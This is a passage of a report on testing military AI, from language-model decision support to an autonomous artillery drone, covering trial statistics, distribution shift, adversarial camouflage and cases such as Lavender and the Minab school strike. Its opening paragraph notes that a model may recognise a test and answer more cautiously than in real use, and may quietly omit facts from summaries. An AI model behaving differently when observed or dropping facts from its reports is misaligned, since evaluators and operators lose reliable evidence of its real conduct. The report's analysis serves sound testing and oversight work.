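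A model may also recognise that it is being tested. A menu that lists a refugee camp beside a weapons factory looks like a test, and a model might answer more cautiously than it would in a long working session full of grid references and fuel figures. Testers can make recognition less likely by inserting test cases into recorded staff work. Refusals are also hard to interpret because developers of commercial models restrict violent content, an issue that *WARBENCH* (2026) raises about its own military scenarios. A model that refuses to discuss a strike hasn't shown that it understands the law, and a military version without the restriction may answer differently.

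All these tests use written scenarios, which state most of the relevant facts. In war, the model may receive a wrong label from image-recognition software and write a convincing argument based on it. The tests also don't involve operators, so the results can't show how many bad suggestions would lead to an attack. A model that leaves one sentence about refugees out of its summary might pass a benchmark and do more harm than a model that fails by openly proposing to bomb a hospital, because any competent officer would refuse that proposal. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the speed at which they work.

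Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting models that fail obvious cases and for finding errors to plant in an experiment with operators. The experiment should run for hours, because Drinkall's results got worse in later turns. It should also check whether operators notice when a model invents a source or drops a fact it mentioned earlier.

### The gap in the US manual

Manual 5000.101 gives no procedure for these tests. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when test procedures for these systems matured, but had not done so by July 2026.

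Other rules partly fill the gap. The department's general instruction on operational testing still calls for trained operators and realistic conditions. The manual also makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI in military systems. Tests by the companies that make the models are a poor substitute because, as Shoker and Dorsey write, the safety tests used to decide whether a model is fit for sale do not cover international law or military decision support.

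Testers can still use some of the manual's methods. Its questions about whether users can interpret a system and notice unexpected behaviour apply as well to a language model as to a camera. Its rules on data are harder to apply because they depend on testers being able to compare the test set with the training data, which is difficult for a model trained on much of the public internet. Testers can instead write new scenarios and keep them off any network the developer can access.

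Testers also have to repeat the experiment when the model changes. CSIS reports that Claude has supplied Maven's language functions so far, but in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. A replacement would make different mistakes and explain them in a different style, so operators who had learned to catch Claude's errors might miss the new ones.

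## How many trials are enough

The artillery drone must label no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 as a target. Suppose it flies over 300 civilian vehicles and labels none of them as targets. A drone that mislabelled 1 vehicle in 200 would produce the same result about 22 per cent of the time. Before relying on such a result, testers have to work out which failure rates it rules out.

### Trials without a failure

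Suppose the drone fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, testers rule out every value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

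p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure means that a drone worse than the limit had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this drone is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Testers can turn the formula round to find how many trials they need, and can extend it to allow a fixed number of failures.

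| Limit to be shown at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 trials | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 9,486 | 12,590 |

The drone has to turn away within two seconds for 99 abort commands in 100. To show that it does, testers need 299 commands without a slow response, or 473 with one. To test recognition, they need the drone to identify 5,990 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Flights over a busy road can supply that many cars and vans fairly quickly, but not that many ambulances. If the drone spares all 60 ambulances in a trial, testers can't rule out that it would attack about 1 in 20.

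Allowing one mistake makes the test longer but makes a good drone more likely to pass. A drone that mislabels 1 vehicle in 10,000 is five times better than the requirement, yet it would pass only about 55 per cent of trials that use 5,990 vehicles and allow no mistakes. If testers use 9,486 vehicles and allow one mistake, it would pass about 75 per cent of the time.

Testers have to decide before they start how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 trials with that one failure allowed. A drone that fails 1 trial in 100 on average can now pass either with no failures in the first 299 trials or with one failure in those trials and none in the rest. This raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, and each further extension raises it again.

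### When trials are not independent

An army might run its 300 trials as 10 sorties of 30 practice dives each. All the dives in a sortie share the same light, dust and smear on the lens. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. A system may enter conditions it handles badly and stay in them for a while, its surroundings may become steadily more stressful, or a first failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more failures.

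Survey statisticians have a simple correction for clustered data. If each sortie has m trials and the correlation between trials in the same sortie is ρ, then:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 dives provide as much information as 300 / 6.8, or about 44, independent dives. The highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out rises from 1 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. If they spread the same 300 dives over 100 sorties of three dives each, these are equivalent to about 214 independent dives, and the limit is about 1.4 per cent. Adding sorties lowers this limit much more than adding dives to each sortie.

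The correction is approximate and requires an estimate of the correlation, ρ. A clean run has no failures from which to estimate it, so testers could use something that varies in every trial, such as the software's confidence that a van is a gun, or earlier tests that did produce failures. Either source may mislead, so they should calculate the limit for several values of ρ.

Salako and Zhao also found that, in some cases, a system that never fails in trials justifies less confidence than one that fails occasionally. A long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable or that the trials were all much alike, and a few isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation.

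### The same drone on the range and in the field

Suppose careful trials show that the drone detects 95 per cent of artillery pieces and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Its precision, the share of its nominations that are right, still depends on civilian traffic, so it can be much higher on a test range than in the crowded box of 10 guns and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| | Test range | Farmland with a main road |
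|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces | 50 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct nominations | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong nominations | 0.5 | 10 |
| Precision | 99% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

Precision falls by half because the farmland has a hundred times as many civilian vehicles for each gun. In general:

precision = (detection rate × guns) / (detection rate × guns + false-positive rate × civilian vehicles)

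With these error rates, most of the drone's nominations are wrong once there are more than 95 civilian vehicles for each gun. Precision also falls as the attacks succeed. If earlier drones have destroyed nine of the ten guns, the next one will make, on average, 0.95 correct nominations and 10 wrong ones, so about 9 per cent of its nominations will be right.

This matters for distinction because the autonomous version of the drone attacks whatever it nominates. About half of its attacks on the farmland would hit civilian vehicles, but almost none would on a range with equal numbers of guns and civilian vehicles. A commander who knew the farmland figure could hardly treat the drone's label as verification that a target is military, and would have to narrow the area or add another check.

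Accuracy is useless to a lawyer here, because it rises from 97 to 99 per cent as the drone becomes far more dangerous to civilians.

Other single figures have similar faults. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing describes the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real targets that a system finds) and treats the two as equally important. A drone with 95 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall therefore has the same F1 score as one with 60 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall, although 5 per cent of the first drone's nominations are wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the second's.

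Adding missed guns and mislabelled civilian vehicles into one count of "failures" can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for software that decides when to override a self-driving car. Separating false alarms from missed dangers made no difference to what an assessor could claim if the software had never failed, but it could make a large difference after a single failure. With the same weak starting assumptions, the combined count then gave the more optimistic answer. An assessor who had only that count could regain the confidence lost after the failure by running more trials without failures, while one who knew the type of failure could not regain it at all.

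Sampling error further weakens the range result. If the drone flies over 299 civilian vehicles and mislabels none of them, testers still can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. So even after a trial with no mistakes, about half of the drone's nominations on the farmland could be wrong.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testing can show an error rate of 1 in 2,000, but that may not be low enough for a large force. If an army sends out 1,000 drones and each flies over 1,000 civilian vehicles, it should expect about 500 mistakes. To limit the expected number to one, the rate would have to be 1 in a million, and testers would need to run about 3 million vehicle encounters without an error.

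Civilian engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years to see a failure.

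They also examined two ways to avoid the problem. One is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other way to show a very low failure rate is to have several separately written programs vote, then multiply their failure rates. This works only if they fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests can't establish independence at very low failure rates either, because testers would have to wait too long to see joint failures.

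The drone's designers could easily make the same mistake. They got the figure of 1 wrongful attack per 2,000 tracked ambulances by multiplying the error rates of its recogniser and its emblem detector, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10. Testers can show these rates separately with 598 and 29 error-free trials respectively, far fewer than the 5,990 needed to test the two together. But separate tests would not show how often dust makes both fail at once.

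Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a different method. Under their assumptions, someone with no prior knowledge of a program who sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would need to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

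They also showed that the returns from testing diminish quickly. In data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

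*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive that far, but by then the public is already sharing the road with it.

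In the study, reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. Drone testers can similarly count wrong nominations, which are much more common than deaths and don't require anyone to be harmed. They then have to estimate separately how often a wrong nomination would kill someone.

### What prior evidence can add

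All these results assume that the tests are the only evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which Strigini defends the RAND conclusion under that assumption. Bayesian methods don't need the assumption, because they combine test results with what an assessor had good reason to believe beforehand.

The difficulty is that a full description of someone's prior beliefs usually includes assumptions that the person can't justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n clean trials, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is within the required limit p is about:

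θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

One analysis of self-driving cars sets a target of one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

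The drone's error limit is 1 in 2,000 vehicles, and its target might be 1 in 20,000. Under the ordinary method, testers need 5,990 vehicles without an error. Under the conservative method, they need about 1,660 if they are 90 per cent confident beforehand that the drone meets the target. With weaker prior evidence they need more than under the ordinary method, about 6,540 at 50 per cent confidence and about 11,400 at 10 per cent.

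The result then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately. The drone's boundary monitor is one, so the method can reasonably reduce the testing of its limits on area. The recogniser is a neural network and has no comparable proof. A developer's good record isn't enough either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is only 90 per cent, even if the new product is similar to the old ones.

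A programme office that wants a short test has a reason to claim high prior confidence. Independent assessors should therefore set the level of prior confidence before the trial, and the test report should also give the result calculated without it.

Prior confidence also helps less after failures. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the cars had caused 43 deaths. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers then took about 79 billion miles with the conservative method, compared with 5 billion with RAND's.

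A software update weakens the evidence too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving a new version needs if assessors reuse the results from an old one that has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. An army that updates its drone every month can't simply add up the trials of all the versions.

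### Combining simulation with live trials

Simulated runs are cheap, and importance sampling can make them more efficient, but testers can't count them as live trials. They can use live flights to correct the simulator's results. They repeat each live scene in simulation, measure how much the live results differ from the simulated ones on average, and add that difference to the result from a much larger set of simulated scenes.

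Suppose the drone misses 5 per cent of guns in 100,000 simulated scenes. In 200 scenes that testers both fly and simulate, it misses 14 guns live and 10 in simulation. The live miss rate is 2 percentage points higher, and adding this to the 5 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 7 per cent. If the drone misses nine of the same guns both live and in simulation, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the live flights alone. Testers would need about 440 live flights to get the same precision without simulation.

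If none of the misses occur in the same scenes, the standard error rises to about 2.4 points, and the testers would have done better to ignore the simulator. The method also helps little with very rare mistakes. If the drone never attacks an ambulance in the 200 paired scenes, live or simulated, the pairs contain almost no information about how well the simulator predicts such attacks.

Statistical theory for such claims is still at an early stage. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) present, as a first step, an example of formal reasoning about how well synthetic and real results agree. They also find that neither testing chosen scenarios nor driving long distances is always better.

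### Restricting use to fit the evidence

The most dependable way to deal with the limits of testing is to rely less on the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Designers who want a safer plant must therefore add separate protection rather than claim that the software is more reliable.

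An army can do something similar with the drone's operating envelope. Suppose it accepts at most 0.05 expected wrongful strikes per mission. After testing 299 civilian vehicles without a false positive, testers can support a claim that the false-positive rate is at most 1 per cent, so the drone may search areas with up to five civilian vehicles. After 5,990, they can support a rate of at most 1 in 2,000, and the limit rises to 100 vehicles. A short trial may therefore be enough for empty desert, provided the commander can reliably count the vehicles there.

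The army could permit the system to operate in more conditions as evidence accumulates, an approach some researchers propose for self-driving cars. A car company learns about nearly every crash, but an army often can't find out what its drone hit, so most of the evidence would have to come from further trials.

### Figures to include in a test report

A reviewer needs enough figures to redo the calculations for a different area or with a more pessimistic assumption. The entries below are for an invented trial of the drone.

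| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and conditions tested | One software version throughout; farmland in daylight |
| Number of different objects and flights | 6,200 civilian vehicles, including 60 ambulances, and 200 guns; 124 flights |
| Each kind of error, counted separately | No civilian vehicles labelled as targets; 10 guns missed |
| Runs left out, with reasons | Two flights, because the camera failed before take-off |
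| Rule fixed before the trial | 6,200 civilian vehicles, no errors allowed |
| Upper limit on the false-positive rate, at 95% confidence | 1 in 2,070 if all vehicles are independent; about 1 in 1,050 if the correlation within a flight is 0.02 |
| The same limit for protected or unusual vehicles | About 1 in 20 for ambulances |
| Lowest precision consistent with the more cautious limit | 91% with 10 guns and 1,000 civilian vehicles; 50% with one gun and 1,000 |
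| Simulated results and prior assumptions | Simulation reported separately; no prior confidence assumed |

The drone made no mistakes on 6,200 civilian vehicles. A programme office could cite this as proof that it met its limit of 1 in 2,000, but only if vehicles filmed on the same flight are independent. Even a correlation of 0.02 would invalidate that claim. Sixty ambulances are also far too few to show that the drone will spare them.

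## Why results on the range may not hold in combat

In the artillery drone's hypothetical trial, the testers chose the conditions, and all 6,200 civilian vehicles were on farmland in daylight. A war will change the surroundings, the data, the pace of work and the enemy's behaviour, and testers can look for the effect of each change before the army fields the drone.

### New sensors and scenery

Recognition software learns whatever features separate guns from other vehicles in its training images, and some of those features may have nothing to do with guns. If most of the guns stood on bare earth and most of the lorries on tarmac, the software may rely partly on the ground, and snow will remove that clue. A replacement thermal camera with different contrast can have a similar effect, though the army may not regard it as a change to the AI. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference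 between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described how developers had given an experimental target-recognition tool images from one sensor, which viewed a single missile at a slant, and then images from another, which viewed several missiles from almost overhead. According to Defense One, he said the tool was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time on the new images, while its own confidence was about 90 per cent. The Air Force published no data, so this is an anecdote, but it is useful because an operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning of the errors.

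Weather has a similar effect. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, the software in the US military's Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are old, and the software has changed since. They also don't separate missed targets from civilian objects labelled as targets, so a lawyer can't tell from them how much these conditions raised the danger to civilians.

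Testers can find this problem early by keeping a whole valley, season or camera out of the training data and then testing the system on it. If the drone finds 95 per cent of guns in familiar valleys and 70 per cent in the new one, the army should expect a similar drop in the next new valley. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and this kind of test would show how unsuitable the data is.

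### An enemy that adapts

An enemy will repeat any trick that works against the drone, whereas snow falls just as often however badly the drone performs in it. The drone's successes also lower its detection rate, because a larger share of the surviving guns are hard to find. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of uncovered guns and 20 per cent of guns under heat-absorbing nets. If 90 of an enemy's 100 guns are uncovered, it will find 83 of them. If it destroys all 83, 9 uncovered guns and 8 netted ones remain, and in the next round it will find only about 57 per cent, even though no gun crew has changed its habits.

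A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Missing them is mainly a military problem, but it can also endanger civilians. A commander whose drones keep finding nothing may ask for a lower confidence threshold, and the software will then also label more farm vehicles as guns.

Before fielding, testers can lend the opposing team a few drones for several weeks and measure how long it takes to find a trick that halves the drones' detection rate. They should also time the repair, including the new tests. If the team finds a trick in three days and the engineers take three weeks to fix it, the drone would have its original detection rate for about one day in eight.

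### Interference from other systems

A weapon often works alone on a range, but in war it depends on other units' radios, transponders and radar data, and a fault in any of these can cause it to fail.

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and hit its radar, believing that an enemy radar had locked onto the aircraft. Patriot used fixed rules, not machine learning, but the causes of its errors also affect newer systems.

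The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered many such missiles, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery had no link to the wider air picture, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The cause of the Navy aircraft's loss is less clear. Analysts have suggested that interference between neighbouring Patriot radars produced a false missile track.

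In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification equipment had also performed poorly in training exercises. Testers had therefore seen the fault, but nobody had fixed it. The board added that about 60 Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone.

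Testers can look for such faults by running the real systems together, as densely packed as they would be in war, and then disabling one at a time. To test the drone, they might switch off a friendly lorry's transponder, delay the map update by an hour, or put 20 drones on the same radio band.

### Use outside the operating envelope

A brigade that has run out of other drones may send the artillery drone over a suburb, although the drone's operating envelope covers only farmland and small villages. The drone can also end up outside its envelope without anyone deciding to take it there, as when refugees arrive in an area that was empty that morning.

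People can also take a tool outside its envelope by using its output to answer a question it wasn't built for. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He later said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector can't establish that the people inside are enemies. The published account doesn't show what other evidence the commander had.

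An exercise can show how strictly commanders and software enforce a system's operating limits. Testers give commanders an urgent mission just outside those limits, then record how many launch anyway and whether the software warns them or blocks the launch.

### Wrong data and a faster tempo

A targeting tool can process a record correctly even though the record is wrong. Tests rarely expose this problem, because testers usually prepare the data themselves and know it is correct. Testers can instead plant outdated entries, such as one that still lists a clinic as a barracks, and count how many reach the final target list. They can also draw a random sample from the real database and compare it with new images of the same places.

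A faster campaign gives operators less time to check each target and an army less chance to learn from its mistakes. If it takes three days to discover that a strike went wrong, a force that attacks 10 targets a day will make about 30 more attacks before it can correct the cause. At the average rate of the 2026 campaign in Iran, about 340 a day, it would make more than 1,000. The target list may also get worse, because planners first strike the sites they have studied for years and then move on to ones they know less well. A trial should therefore run at the planned wartime tempo for several days, and then faster, and staff should learn of errors as late as they would in war.

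### Conditions that nobody sampled

Confidence limits offer no protection against these changes. The formula behind a limit such as 1 in 2,000 assumes that the vehicles in the trial and the vehicles in the war come from the same population. If a fraction s of the vehicles in the war are in conditions the trial left out, the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence is:

(1 − s) × limit from the trial + s × 1

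The last term contains a 1 because the trial doesn't rule out a 100 per cent failure rate in the untested conditions. Suppose a tenth of the vehicles will be in snow, and the drone has never flown over snow. The highest overall failure rate that the trial can't rule out is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 per cent. Flying over another million vehicles on dry ground would barely lower it.

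Nobody expects the drone to attack every vehicle it sees in the snow. But that expectation comes from engineering judgement, and the trial adds nothing to it. A small amount of the right data helps far more. If the drone flies over 299 civilian vehicles in snow without a mistake, the limit there falls to 1 per cent and the overall limit to about 1 in 690. (Each of the two limits has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined one has at least 90.)

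### The reported sample check on Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. Shoker and Dorsey repeat a report that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate each target.

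The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the database exists, but the sample check, its result and the 20-second figure rest on anonymous testimony. The two accounts have not been reconciled, and in June 2026 Human Rights Watch still listed Lavender among systems that use AI to classify people or objects.

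If the check took place as described, it was a weak basis for attacks. A ten per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors. A link to Hamas also doesn't make someone a lawful target, because the organisation employed clerks and police officers as well as fighters. And the check applied only to that week's list. One officer told +972 that at times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then began to list civil defence workers and police. Each such change alters who is on the list, so the army would have needed to check a new sample each time against evidence that Lavender had not used.

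### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The US campaign in Iran reached 13,000 targets in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that its opening tempo was more than twice that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different account, citing former officers and people familiar with the bombing. In this account, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets and takes fixed sites from lists people have compiled over decades. Both accounts could be partly right, because software can rank and package targets that analysts listed years ago.

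The worst known mistake of the campaign came on 28 February, when at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission found in September "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding concerns the attack itself, whichever tools the planners used.

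The cause seems to have been outdated US targeting data that still listed the school's building as part of the military base next door. The building had once belonged to the base, but a New York Times analysis of satellite data, summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), found that a fence had separated the two by 2016 at the latest. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the preliminary US investigation pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list.

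How the error survived is less certain, because the accounts come from unnamed officials.

- One analyst had doubted the building's status as early as 2019, according to public reporting cited in a July letter from Senator Kaine's office, but the military kept revalidating it as a target.
- The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, attributes the failure to a missed analyst's note and to intelligence systems that did not exchange data.
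- Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

These accounts are compatible, since an analyst's note is different from a warning about the age of a file. But the remedy depends on whether people saw a warning. They need better software if they never saw one, and more time or different orders if they saw one and ignored it.

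Critics blamed AI for the strike almost at once. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, and that Claude does not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts for missing changes in the satellite images and not recording public information about the school. None of these accounts contains evidence that Claude or Maven's recognition software selected the building, but they don't rule out an indirect role. If AI made it possible to plan 1,000 strikes in a day, it may have added to the rush that Cohen's sources describe. The investigation could clarify this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September.

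Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search was enough to find the school. That is plausible for a system connected to such sources and told to check every target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official databases by itself. Its warnings go to people, and if Cohen's sources are right, people had already overridden similar warnings.

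A test of the whole process might have caught the error, but tests of Maven's image recognition alone would not have, however thorough. Testers could have taken 200 sites whose use had changed, left the old entries in the database, had the staff work through 1,000 targets a day, and counted how many of the 200 they approved.

### The comparison with people

Defenders of military AI can reply that people also do worse in combat. Under pressure, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification of an airliner, and people seem to have made the main mistakes at Minab. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common during operations. On this view, if a machine performs worse in combat than on the range, that counts against it only if people's performance would decline less.

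This is a valid way to choose between the drone and human operators, but it means the range result can't settle the choice either way. Suppose operators mislabel 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 on the range and 1 in 200 in combat, while the drone goes from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. Both error rates have risen fivefold, and the drone's is still half the operators'. If the drone's rate rises to 1 in 50 instead, it is four times theirs.

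Comparing AI with human operators leaves out some things, however, including the larger number of attacks that AI makes possible. Different operators tend to make different mistakes, but copies of the same software share the same faults, so a trick that fools one drone will fool a thousand others running it. And an attacker who skipped a feasible check has broken the law even if a tired officer would have skipped it too.

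The public evidence is thin. In Maven's 2024 figures, analysts did better than the software overall, but their 84 per cent score is not specific to bad weather, so it can't be used to compare how much accuracy each lost in those conditions. Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia after Maven was introduced there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced harm. That counts against the strongest claims for AI, but it doesn't isolate the software's effect, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. Shoker and Dorsey also consider the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor.

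Better evidence would have to come from both before and after fielding. Before fielding, testers who compare operators with and without the software could also test the software alone, then make conditions steadily worse for all three with fog, jamming, lost sleep and shorter deadlines. After fielding, the army could record who or what nominated each target and send independent investigators to a random sample of strike sites, including those of strikes it had counted as successes. For similar targets, the investigators would compare how many wrongful strikes each source of nominations led to, per attack and per month.

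The second study is possible only if an army is willing to examine its own strikes. According to Cohen, the Pentagon had not, as of early July, ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, even for Minab. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Until armies collect and release such data, the claim that AI holds up better than people in combat will remain a hypothesis.

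### What testers can do about the gap

Testers can first try a wider range of scenarios. The drone's table of factors should include the age of the map, a failed transponder and the number of targets per hour, as well as rain and dust. No table will include everything, so testers also need to know how the drone behaves as conditions become unfamiliar.

They can find out by worsening one condition in steps. The invented results below are for visibility.

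| Visibility | Guns found | Civilian vehicles labelled as targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 95% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 km | 91% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1 km | 82% | 1 in 700 |
| 500 m | 55% | 1 in 90 |

When visibility drops from 2 kilometres to 1, the share of guns found falls by 9 percentage points, but the rate of dangerous mistakes nearly quadruples. A report that gave only the detection rate would not show this increase. The drone's operating envelope allowed flights in visibility down to 1 kilometre, and these results are a reason to raise the minimum to 2. Since learned software can fail abruptly, testers should add a few runs at visibility levels between those already tested.

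Software can also check for unfamiliar inputs. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before labelling it. A detector can compare a new image's list with those of the training images, and refer the image to a person if none are similar. The network's confidence score is a poor substitute for this check, as the Air Force tool showed.

Engineers test the detector by leaving a whole category, such as tracked ambulances, out of training and counting how many of those vehicles it flags. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them unfamiliar, it would refer 125 to the operator and miss 20 unfamiliar ones. If the drone mislabels a tenth of unfamiliar vehicles as guns, the detector would cut the expected number of these mistakes from 10 to 2, provided the operator corrects all those among the referred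 vehicles. The real improvement may be smaller, because if an ambulance closely resembles a gun, the recogniser is likely to mislabel it and the detector is likely to miss it.

The remaining option is to narrow the permitted use to what the tests covered, and to have the software enforce the limits where it can. The software could block a launch if the drone's camera measures visibility below 2 kilometres, if the map of the box is more than a day old, or if the box contains a mapped village. The drone's approval could also lapse after 60 days unless the opposing team has tested it again using the enemy's latest camouflage. These limits make the drone less useful militarily, since an enemy that learns of them will move its guns in fog. A commander who then wants to lift the visibility limit should first have to ask the testers for flights in fog.

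## Using test evidence in a weapons review

The limits that testers recommend for the artillery drone, such as visibility of at least 2 kilometres and no mapped village in the box, are not binding until someone with authority imposes them. A weapons reviewer, who may be a committee or a single official, can do this by making them conditions of the drone's legal approval. But the reviewer has to choose the limits using evidence that other people collected.

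### When a state has to conduct a review

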